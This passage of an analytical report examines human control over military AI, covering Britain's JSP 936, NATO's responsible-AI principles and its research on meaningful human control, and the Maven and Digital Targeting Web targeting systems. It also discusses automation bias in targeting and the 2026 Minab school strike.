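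Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. Read literally, the 2022 policy contains no such requirement, as Carns's example of the missiles shows. American officers had misread their own directive in the same way. But some officials do want more flexibility than the policy gives them, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, goes further, reporting that the ministry began a review of its rules on autonomous systems in February on the grounds that they were outdated.

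The formal position has not changed. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament in a written answer that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, which relays the answer, adds that Britain has joined the consensus at the United Nations on preparing a new instrument about such weapons. Pollard's wording is compatible with what Carns said if setting a weapon's limits counts as involvement, but not if "out of the loop" means that nobody sets them.

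#### The case for flexibility

Supporters of looser rules point to speed, numbers and jamming. Major General Rupert Jones, a retired British officer, describes war as a race to decide faster than the enemy, in which quick, imperfect decisions can win the initiative (Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*). Carns said in Riga that 12,000 drones flew within 24 hours during one recent battle (UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit*).

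Jamming is a stronger argument for letting drones attack without human approval than their number is. If each of the 12,000 drones needed a minute of somebody's attention before attacking, the work would take 200 hours, which 25 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Busy periods would require more people, and a proper judgement may take longer than a minute, but an army that can launch 12,000 drones can probably find the staff. When the enemy jams the link, however, no operator can approve an attack, and the drone must either abort or continue alone. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets in these conditions.

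Rules can also fall behind the technology. In the UK government's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton said that the length of the cyber tasks AI can handle was doubling every four or five months. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, enough time for about five doublings. In June 2026 the government launched a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce under Knighton, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls (UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*). Faster buying need not weaken the safeguards, since JSP 936 already lets low-risk projects go through quickly. But exempting the taskforce from trials with operators would be a mistake, because its first projects include intelligence analysis and military planning, where a wrong recommendation can be hard to spot.

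#### The critics' case

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told the same audience as Jones that the tension between autonomy and control is inherent in the technology. She thinks better procedures cannot remove it and people will become less involved in decisions. The lawyer Jessica Dorsey, whom TecnoAndroid quotes, expects reduced oversight to strain the rules on accountability, predictability and the protection of civilians.

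Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry carries out its policy. They cite reports that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. JSP 936 already requires testing, so their case for openness is stronger. The ministry writes the rules, grants the exceptions and judges its own compliance, and outsiders see only a summary. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the campaign group Action on Armed Violence makes a similar complaint about secrecy, and about reliance on contractors.

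Overton's most serious charge from a human factors point of view is that the ministry fails to record civilian harm (Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*). JSP 936 requires users to monitor performance in service. Without records of civilian harm, that monitoring will miss errors that inflate operators' trust when they go undiscovered.

Carns could have much of the flexibility he wants under the existing rules. For a drone that loses its link, the project team would specify in advance what the drone may attack, where and for how long, and who is accountable, and then test whether it keeps to those limits. Like the contracts of Taylor's pilots, this works only for circumstances that can be described beforehand. If "when required" means that a commander under fire may decide to let a weapon operate on its own in untested conditions, JSP 936 currently forbids it, and the ministry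 would have to change more than a phrase to allow it.

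## NATO's principles and its research on meaningful human control

Britain has also endorsed NATO's first AI strategy, a much shorter text than JSP 936. The alliance's defence ministers adopted it in October 2021, and it contains six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. By then a group of NATO researchers had spent more than a year on the narrower problem of what a person needs in order to control an AI system. The two efforts deal with much the same subject but have had little visible effect on each other.

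### The six principles

NATO and its members commit to following the principles in any AI applications they develop or consider deploying, "at the various stages of their lifecycles". The commitments are summarised below.

| Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Obey national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
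| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for reviewing it |
| Reliability | Give each application well-defined uses, and test it for those uses throughout its life |
| Governability | Allow appropriate human-machine interaction, detect unintended consequences, and be able to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Bias mitigation | Take steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data |

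The principles drew on members' own approaches and on work in international forums, according to VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up*. NATO's phrases about judgement and care, well-defined uses and deactivation closely follow the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020.

NATO also adopted the word "appropriate" from the American directive, where one department decides what it means. The word appears in three of NATO's six principles, and each of the 32 member governments can decide its meaning for itself.

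Governability is the principle closest to human factors, but it is easy to satisfy on paper because it requires the ability to stop a system without specifying who must be able to stop it or how quickly. Patriot would arguably have met this requirement in 2003, since its crews had several ways to stop an engagement.

### What binds member states

Members' commitment to the principles is political, and only the principle of lawfulness restates obligations that already bind them. On matters the other principles cover, soldiers must obey national rules such as JSP 936 or the American directive. NATO acknowledges that some members had their own principles before 2021. The principles have more force when NATO buys a system itself, as it did with the targeting software Maven in 2025, because it can write them into its requirements.

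NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum for Allies, helps members put the principles into practice. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said that the board provides guidance, "sets limits" and helps Allies exchange information (Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*). As a forum, it can set limits only if its members agree to observe them. In 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for AI, which may be its most practical project because buyers could check products against it.

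### The 2024 revision

NATO revised the strategy at its Washington summit in July 2024, mainly because of generative AI. It published only a summary, in which Breaking Defense found few details. NATO (2024) listed priorities including carrying out the principles, making members' AI systems work together, and cooperating more closely with industry and universities. Army Technology's *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns* (2024) adds that the strategy recognised AI-enabled disinformation as a concern for the first time.

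NATO restated the six principles unchanged and called it vital to use the new technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Generative AI makes it harder to apply the principle that AI should be "appropriately understandable". A language model can write a fluent reason for a recommendation even if that reason had nothing to do with how it reached the recommendation. The operator then has an explanation in the ordinary sense, but not the kind that helped Mercado's participants reject bad advice. The principle's wording could cover either kind.

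### The five questions put to the principles

The six principles call for appropriate human-machine interaction but do not specify who assigns functions to the machine. They require a means of stopping a system but set no standard for the time or information an operator needs to use it. The reliability principle calls for testing throughout a system's life. Calibrated trust depends on this evidence, but the principles do not require anyone to show the results to operators. They also do not mention training or require operator and machine to be tested together.

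The one-page text is meant to give 32 countries a common vocabulary and a starting point for their own rules, and Britain's rules show how much a government can build on such a text. It could not reasonably be expected to set a minimum warning time for missile crews. But it could easily have included a sentence on training, and the omission is strange after the experience with Patriot.

### A definition with three conditions

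The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013 as a proposed legal requirement for individual attacks. NATO's researchers took it up a few years later and gave it a broader meaning. Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has chaired several of the NATO groups. Van Diggelen's slides about the first group, *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI-based systems* (2019), set out two opposing positions. On one view, battle is too fast for people, and machines with artificial ethics could make war more humane. On the other, people must control each attack, and only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee that they do.

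The team wanted something between the two. Its members included the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, NASA, and German and Swedish institutes. Under its definition, people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not.

Two larger efforts followed under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel. A workshop, HFM-322, published its report in 2023. A task group, HFM-330, began in February 2020 with scientists from six countries, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *New NATO working group on controllability of intelligent systems* (2020). The task group's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, from NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), is dated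 December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

A person can meet two of the definition's three conditions and still lack control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have withheld fire and perhaps had enough time to decide, but their choice was not informed.

Van Diggelen's slides describe a harder case, in which a Dutch warship detects small craft moving towards it. Some are probably fishing boats and others fast attack craft, and a slow flying object is probably a drone. Suppose there are twelve boats five nautical miles away, approaching at 40 knots, and the captain must decide about each before it comes within one mile. The boats cover the four miles in six minutes, so a single operator has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, the operator has time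 to check four boats, and any approval for the other eight is given without a proper check.

A better display might shorten the check. The captain could also assign three operators, who would have time to check all twelve boats, or send up the ship's helicopter earlier. If the helicopter found the boats at 15 miles, one operator would have 21 minutes, or 105 seconds per boat. Whether the operator has control at the decisive moment therefore depends on staffing and earlier orders.

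### People, machine, training and organisation

According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the HFM-330 group found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but differing views on what it involves. The group treats it as part of a complex socio-technical system, meaning the people, machines and organisation that produce a result together. On this view, control depends on more than a switch or a screen. On the cruiser *Gettysburg*, for example, one weak point was the handover between watches.

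Human systems integration, the discipline in the report's title, means planning a system's crew, training, safety and equipment together from the start. The task group classifies control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, whether one person holds it or several share it, and whether it is direct or indirect. An operator who steers a robot controls it directly, while an officer who closes a road to keep civilians away from the robot controls the outcome indirectly.

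Auto-GCAS shows that people can exercise real control over a system in advance. Test pilots helped decide how late the computer should act, and they did so long before the system had saved anyone.

In a summary of a paper written with three colleagues, van Diggelen proposes methods for analysing, designing and evaluating this kind of control. For a weapon, analysis would mean identifying the morally significant decisions and the situations in which they arise. Designers would then choose between "team design patterns", which are standard outlines of who does what and when tasks pass between person and machine. In one pattern, a person supervises the machine throughout. In another, the machine works alone and calls a person when it recognises a moral decision. The second pattern requires less of the person's attention but depends on the machine to recognise such decisions, which is often difficult.

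Van Diggelen also wants to restrict a machine's autonomy according to context. It might move freely in an empty field but need approval in a village. He prefers designing person and machine as a team to keeping the person as a failsafe, and Bainbridge's argument about taking over from a machine supports him. NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) reached a similar view after a workshop with military staff. Its *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) names cultural adaptation, knowledge of the system, trust and training as the conditions for real teamwork.

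### An armed robot in a tunnel

HFM-330's scenarios include an armed ground robot in a tunnel. Radio signals travel poorly underground, so the operator may lose contact just when a decision is needed. The details below are invented to show how the group's idea of control would work in practice.

An army wants a tracked robot with a camera and a machine gun to search tunnels ahead of its infantry. The buyers and engineers decide that the robot may navigate by itself and mark people in its video, that only the operator may fire, and that the gun will lock if the link fails. In trials, soldiers need 12 seconds to tell a rifle from a tool in poor light, so the engineers make the robot stop whenever it detects a person. These decisions, made years before any operation, determine what will happen in many encounters that the buyers and engineers will not see.

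Instructors then train the operators with decoys and cut the link without warning, so that they learn what the robot does alone.

The company commander exercises control next, an hour before the robot enters a particular tunnel. Enemy fighters have used the tunnel, but villagers sheltered there last month. She has an interpreter call the villagers out by loudspeaker and waits for them. She confirms that no friendly troops are at the far entrance, and limits the robot to the first 200 metres. Most of this is indirect control, because it changes whom the robot will meet.

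After 120 metres the robot stops in front of a figure that its software marks as armed. The operator looks for 12 seconds, sees that the "rifle" is a crutch, and holds fire. This is the only moment when one person directly controls the use of force. At 150 metres the link fails for half a minute. The operator can do nothing, but the gun locks and the robot backs up until the signal returns, as its engineers decided it should.

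Afterwards, a review team compares the recording with the software's labels and finds the same mistake in three of the robot's last 60 searches. The army tells its operators about the fault, retrains the software and repeats the trials before using the robot underground again. Without the review, the fault would have gone unnoticed, because the operator's good judgement kept people from being hurt and the search looked like a success.

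AutoPractices, a toolkit from researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, divides the life of a military AI system in much the same way. Its nine stages run from before development to review, reuse or retirement, and one is devoted to education, training and human-system integration.

### Which findings reached policy

The table puts the five questions to the research and names the nearest rule in the documents covered so far.

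| Question | Answer in the NATO research | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns functions? | Designers, openly and for each situation; commanders can restrict them further | JSP 936's compulsory analysis of functions |
| Can the operator intervene? | Control requires an informed choice in sufficient time | The US definition of a supervised weapon, with no minimum time |
| Is trust matched to reliability? | Trust belongs to the design of the team, with no agreed measure | JSP 936's recommended training to calibrate trust |
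| What training? | Training is part of control | British and American rules on competence |
| Are operator and machine tested together? | Yes, but the measures are unfinished | The second senior review in the US directive |

None of the nearest rules is a NATO principle. Ministers endorsed the principles before either research report came out, so the original text could not have drawn on the reports. The 2024 revision came a year after the workshop report and could have drawn on it, but the six principles stayed the same and still do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The principles' influence on the research is clearer, since HFM-330's report has a section on how its subject relates to them.

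An AI handbook from the JAPCC, NATO's centre of excellence for air power, lists meaningful human control among its ethical considerations and stresses the importance of keeping a human in or on the loop. The handbook is guidance and does not bind commanders.

The research is most likely to have affected binding rules in Britain. British defence scientists took part from the beginning, and both JSP 936 and the group's work address context and the whole life of a system. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the same British laboratory, uses the ministry's own phrase and draws on four years of HFM-330's work, but states that it is not British policy. People who worked on both HFM-330 and JSP 936 may well have carried ideas between them, in which case it is hard to say where the ideas began.

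### Is the concept too vague to test?

Critics can find support for this complaint within NATO. The executive summary of a symposium on meaningful human control in information warfare (NATO STO) still called for "robust evaluation metrics" and raised the concern that human factors would again be the first thing sacrificed for speed. If specialists who have worked on the concept for years cannot measure it, procurement officers cannot reasonably be expected to do so.

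Researchers reply that the concept needs to be translated into design requirements, and several have tried. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) argues for doing this in armed forces. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework intended for any technology. Calvert works on transport, where mistakes are usually easier to discover than after a military strike, so a method designed for cars may not work for weapons.

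The NATO definition is easier to test than its critics suggest, at least for control in real time. Testers could stage 40 situations in which the system is about to do something wrong, hidden among many more in which it works properly. They would count how often operators notice the problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. Suppose operators notice in 31 cases, understand in 24 and succeed in 18. They had effective control in 45 per cent of the 40 cases. They failed in nine cases because of poor monitoring, in seven because they misunderstood the problem and in six because they lacked the time or means to act. Deciding whether 45 per cent is acceptable, which it surely is not for a machine gun, is a judgement about risk rather than about what the definition means.

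Control exercised beforehand is harder to measure. Testers can check that the robot's gun locks when the link fails, but they cannot easily test whether the commander knew enough about the tunnel.

### Who is in control at the moment of attack?

In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control while planning an attack, is too permissive. They say it is little help with dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that appear during an operation, because nobody knew about those targets at the planning stage. They find it especially troubling where civilians are present, since the weapon may act without restraint after launch.

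They do not want a person to approve every shot either. They think a uniform rule for every weapon would be too restrictive, so they propose rules that vary with the weapon and its use. But they insist that people must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon, be answerable for unlawful attacks, and make the decisions that affect people's lives. Van Diggelen would rather replace the first of these, the failsafe role, with teamwork.

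*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the fullest reply. Devitt, who also contributed to HFM-322, compares the problem to medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive for when they can no longer decide. A commander could likewise write an "advance control directive" that authorises particular actions in particular future conditions. This lets the commander think carefully while that is still possible, and leaves a record of who decided what. Taylor's pilots made similar contracts with their computer.

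The comparison is weak in one respect, because a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it, whereas a patient's mainly affects the patient. An advance directive also depends on a good description of the conditions. Suppose the army lets the tunnel robot return fire after losing its link, provided that it detects a muzzle flash within 30 metres. This seemingly narrow rule could make the robot fire on a friendly patrol that mistook it for an enemy and shot first. The patrol could have entered by the other end of the tunnel after the commander checked that entrance an hour earlier. An advance directive is therefore most convincing when it expires soon and conditions cannot change much before the weapon acts.

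Spreading control over many people also risks each relying on the others. If designers, commander and operator each miss one dangerous error in ten, independently of one another, one in a thousand gets past all three. If each relaxes because of the other two and misses half, one in eight gets through. HFM-330's emphasis on shared control accurately describes how armed forces work, but a project that adopts it also needs to name the person who can call off the attack and the last moment they can do so. That person is the operator for the robot with a locked gun, and the commander for the robot that returns fire alone. The commander's last chance to call off the attack comes when the link fails.

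### Different rules in one coalition

Governments that send troops on a NATO operation can attach caveats, which are national limits on what those troops may do. In Afghanistan, some contingents could not normally fight outside their assigned region. Caveats on autonomous weapons would be harder to manage, because one country's machine may depend on another country's data, airspace or staff.

In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO treats the six principles as a common baseline for trustworthiness and interoperability. They should make it easier for Allies to discuss each other's systems and compare test results. They will not remove the differences between Allies, since two countries can both require "appropriate" judgement and still disagree about what to permit.

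Suppose the tunnel robot belongs to a country that lets it return fire without a link, and the infantry at the far entrance come from one that does not. Officers from both countries serve in the brigade headquarters. It is unclear whether the second country's engineers may supply the map that the robot uses, or whether its duty officer may approve the mission. The JAPCC handbook correctly leaves commanders responsible for complying with NATO's principles and national law, but this commander has two sets of national rules to satisfy.

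The brigade could apply the stricter rule to everyone. Operators would have only one rule to remember, but the first country would lose a capability it considers lawful. Alternatively, each country could follow its own rules in its own sector. Coalition air headquarters already have "red card holders", national officers who can veto their country's part in a strike. This veto works when a strike takes hours to plan. In a tunnel, the national officer has to set it beforehand as a limit in the robot's orders, and so becomes one more person exercising prior control.

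Separate rules for each national sector burden the operator. If the robot crosses three sectors, and its orders in each depend on whether the link is working and whether civilians are nearby, the operator must remember twelve combinations. The console should therefore display the rule that applies at the robot's current position, and multinational exercises should include crossing from one sector to another with the link down.

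## AI decision support in targeting: Maven and the Digital Targeting Web

Staff who plan an air campaign may have to review hundreds of files about buildings in a day. Software now compiles and ranks much of this material. The staff work from these files, whereas the operator of the tunnel robot can look at the person whom the software has marked as armed. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Britain is building one with similar aims called the Digital Targeting Web. Both are decision support systems, and because a person formally approves each strike, rules on autonomous weapons mostly do not apply to them.

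### From sensor data to a ranked list

Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is hidden in a wood. The software collects data that might relate to it, such as a satellite image, an intercepted radio signal and a soldier's report. An image classifier marks a shape in the picture as a launcher and gives a confidence score. The software then works out whether the image, the signal and the report refer to the same object, a step called fusion, and compares the result with databases of known units and sites. It ranks the launcher against other possible targets, perhaps by the threat it poses and how soon it may move, and pairs it with a weapon in range. An officer sees an entry near the top of a list, with a location, a picture and a suggested weapon.

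General John Cogbill of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps told a conference in 2024, according to MeriTalk, that its Maven exercises began with feeding in data, using AI to find potential targets and passing them digitally to a shooter. Retired General Sir Richard Barrons told British MPs in July 2026 that the Digital Targeting Web's support would include "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems" (Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*). On the four-stage model, such software does most of the acquisition and analysis and much of the choosing.

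Each step can introduce an error. If the classifier, the fusion, the database match and the location are each right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right in only about 89 per cent of cases (0.97⁴). An officer who sees the classifier's 97 per cent score next to the target will then overestimate how reliable the recommendation is. Real classifiers may be much less accurate. In some early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, though newer models have probably made those figures out of date.

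The classifier matters less for buildings and bases. Armed forces keep libraries of potential targets long before a war, and the main risk when planners use them is that a record is out of date.

People can catch errors at several points. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews. A lawyer who reviews a file in Maven can judge whether the described strike would be lawful, but will usually have no separate evidence that the description is true. Approvals from several people who rely on the same faulty record are therefore not independent checks.

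### Staff numbers and speed

The best-known figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the account of the study in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group, says the corps needed 20 soldiers. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

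The comparison of 20 soldiers with 2,000 comes from exercises, where a wrong target kills nobody. It measures efficiency, and the published summaries do not give the share of targets that were correct. It may also leave out people whose work the software depends on, such as the Palantir employees who keep Maven running inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal, and nobody has reported a unit achieving it.

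CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review of one of those strikes told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Staff had reassessed and approved the targets over the preceding days, work that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts, so the number of strikes does not show how many targets they reviewed in a day. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available.

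The Pentagon decided in 2026 to make Maven a formal program of record, with an established place in the budget, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). NATO finalised the purchase of its own version on 25 March 2025, for the command that runs its operations (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). The defence publisher Janes reports that this version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with security accreditation for use on classified networks in exercises and missions. NATO staff built more than 50 applications on it during 2025. This kind of accreditation is about protecting secrets, and a system can pass it without anyone measuring how often its users accept a wrong recommendation. Vice Admiral Morley, also quoted by Janes, said NATO was still "at the foothills" of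 understanding what Maven could do.

### Seconds per review

The time available for each review follows from three numbers. If *R* reviewers each spend *H* hours a day on *N* recommendations, then

seconds per review = 3,600*RH* / *N*

If 20 soldiers met the published goal of 1,000 decisions in an hour, they would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If four people had to look at every decision, each would have 18 seconds. A single commander who approved all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. These calculations indicate only the rough scale, because many tactical decisions are not strikes and the figures of 20 soldiers and 1,000 decisions were not presented as describing one team at work.

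In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, and one recommendation in twenty is wrong. A proper check takes ten minutes and catches nine errors in ten. The reviewers check as many recommendations as they can and approve the rest unread.

| Recommendations a day | Average time for each | Share properly checked | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 min | 100% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
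| 1,000 | 4 min 48 s | 48% | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 72 s | 12% | 200 | 22 | 178 |

The ten reviewers can do 480 proper checks a day, which catch about 22 errors however many recommendations arrive. Above 480 recommendations a day, almost every additional error gets through. The software is equally accurate in all three rows, so a test of the software alone would show no difference between them. To check all 4,000 recommendations properly, the headquarters would need 84 reviewers and would lose much of the staff savings that justified buying the software.

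Reviewers also have less time than average during busy periods. At 1,000 recommendations a day, they have nearly five minutes for each, but if half arrive in one hour, they have only 72 seconds for each during that hour. Loads of this size are plausible across a large force. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology briefing office, Ukraine's government credits its DELTA system with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, though many separate units share that work.

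A sensible remedy is to spend the time where it matters most, with a quick look at a tank in open country and a long one at a building in a town, but a person or software must sort the files first. If software does it, a building that the database wrongly lists as an isolated barracks may be marked for quick approval.

### What people do with advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz oversaw the 2023 revision of the US directive on autonomous weapons. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The experimenters described the adviser as highly competent to some participants and less competent to others.

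Participants' knowledge of AI affected how they used its advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser's competence also influenced participants' use of the advice.

A half-day course on a targeting system might move staff from mild suspicion to misplaced confidence, which is worse than no course if they then approve strikes. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so the experiment does not show that teaching someone a little about AI would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public who had no training in identifying aircraft and risked nothing by being wrong. Serving officers might be more careful, or more used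 to following a system their commanders have told them to use. Repeating the experiment with targeting staff, using target files instead of aircraft, would be more useful than another survey of public opinion.

### Why weapons rules stop short

The US directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A Tomahawk cruise missile is therefore not autonomous, even if a program suggested the target and an officer agreed in ten seconds. The directive does not cover the program unless the program is part of a weapon system.

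Suppose two programs produce the same list of 300 recommended targets in a shift. The first requires an officer to approve each target, while the second fires at each one unless the officer objects. Only the second would normally need senior review. Yet if 15 of the recommendations are wrong, and the officer approves all 300 in the first program and objects to none in the second, both programs hit the same 15 wrong targets.

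Formal approval still has some value because it identifies who made each decision, lets an officer with doubts stop without having to act faster than the machine, and limits how fast the force can fire. But whether it catches errors depends on the officer's time and evidence, which the directive's classification of the weapon leaves out. A simple addition would be to record how often reviewers reject recommendations, and to insert some that are known to be wrong during exercises. If a headquarters rejects one recommendation in a thousand when one in twenty is wrong, its human review is only nominal. JSP 936 covers advisory software, so Britain could add such a requirement there.

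### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawks struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. No official finding attributes the strike to an AI error. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the most detailed account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

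According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the intelligence record still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separating walls by 2017 and a painted playground in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with the old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

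The officials blamed a series of smaller failures, including the compressed schedule and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed a problem.

The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be true, because a program can work as its contract specifies while its users assume it does something more. Lee and See would call this a failure of specificity, since users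 who trusted Maven to combine data also trusted it to perform a function it did not have.

This reading depends on the anonymous officials being right about what their colleagues expected. The New Indian Express points out in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and they criticised the United States for failing to do everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that falls on people whatever software they use.

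### The revised American doctrine

The Joint Staff's targeting doctrine is the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at. The newest public edition dates from 2018. The April 2026 revision is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know its contents only through Bloomberg's account, which NDTV carried.

In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Joint Staff describes present systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that "a human initiates actions". It foresees a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is a move from level 5 to level 6 or higher.

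The word "actions" could mean sending a drone to take another photograph or launching a missile, and it is unclear from Bloomberg's quotations which the Joint Staff has in mind. Letting the AI send the drone while an officer watches saves time at little risk, and may give the officer better evidence. If the AI launches a missile under the same supervision, the officer has a veto and perhaps a few seconds to use it. Launching weapons in this way would at least bring the system closer to the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and so to senior review.

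The doctrine also states that forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting reminds readers that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes and for obeying the law of war. The Joint Staff considers "unambiguous ethical guidelines" necessary but does not supply them.

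The Joint Staff rightly names over-reliance, which the British rules mention only indirectly. But it proposes oversight as the remedy, and the people providing the oversight are the ones who over-rely. Dzindolet's students and Rovira's participants were all overseeing an aid when they accepted its mistakes. The Joint Staff also notes that AI can analyse intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity. This is a reason to use AI, but Bainbridge thought humans could not check a system under that condition. The warning would be more useful with a limit, such as a maximum number of recommendations per reviewer.

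A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The revision also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It is unclear whether any of it reflects the war with Iran, which had begun only weeks before.

On 25 June the Pentagon announced further AI tools to "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The tools will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, but will not select or strike targets by themselves. Continuous scanning can produce any number of options at any hour, so reviewers' workload will depend on how many the designers allow through.

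### The British Digital Targeting Web

Britain's Digital Targeting Web will be a set of connected services rather than one product. POST describes three elements: sensors that detect something, "deciders" that judge what it is and what to do about it, and "effectors", such as jets, guns or cyber units, that act. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027, and has announced £1 billion for it. Delays to the ministry's other digital projects could hold up the web.

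POST gives two imaginary examples. In one, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for an island base and shoots some down. Data on the rest go automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to intercept. In the other, a ground radar picks up a suspected tank. The system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon close by.

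The tank example shows how such a network could help an operator. The drone's camera can show something the radar cannot, which is the kind of independent evidence the Patriot crew lacked when it shot down the Tornado. The benefit is smaller if the drone confirms only that something is there, or if a classifier also labels the drone's video and the commander sees only the label.

#### What the ministry has asked industry for

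*The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), the most informative official source, lists problems for companies to solve. The ministry wants software that identifies targets automatically from all sources, presents them to users and helps plan what to do about them. One guiding principle is "Assume automation; prove trust". Released slides reportedly go further and describe the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

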